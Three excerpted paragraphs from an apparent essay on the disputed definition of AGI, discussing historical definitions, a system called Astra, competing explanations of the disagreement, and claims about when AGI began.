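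Researchers had no single clear definition of AGI even when it was a distant prospect. Goertzel wanted machines that could learn to solve unfamiliar problems, while Nilsson wanted machines that could do people's jobs, including cleaning. By the mid-2000s, one survey had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. By every serious definition, a chess program or a spam filter was not AGI, so nobody had to choose between them. Astra is strong by some standards, weak by others and untested by many, so whether it counts as AGI now depends on the definition.

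Put that way, Irving's explanation fits September better than the other two. It explains why people who had not changed their standards could honestly disagree, and why the dispute became heated just when a machine could pass some of the tests but not others. Unlike the contested-concept account, it also predicts that if AI improves enough to pass even the strictest tests, people will agree again, as they did when machines failed all of them. If respected researchers still denied that such a machine was an AGI, Gallie's idea would look stronger.

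On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as next year because AI is speeding up research. Such a machine would meet every definition of AGI based on mental ability. People could then agree that AGI existed but still disagree about when it had begun. Agüera y Arcas would say 2023, Forrester would say 2026, and Marcus would presumably choose the year a machine completed its eighth task.
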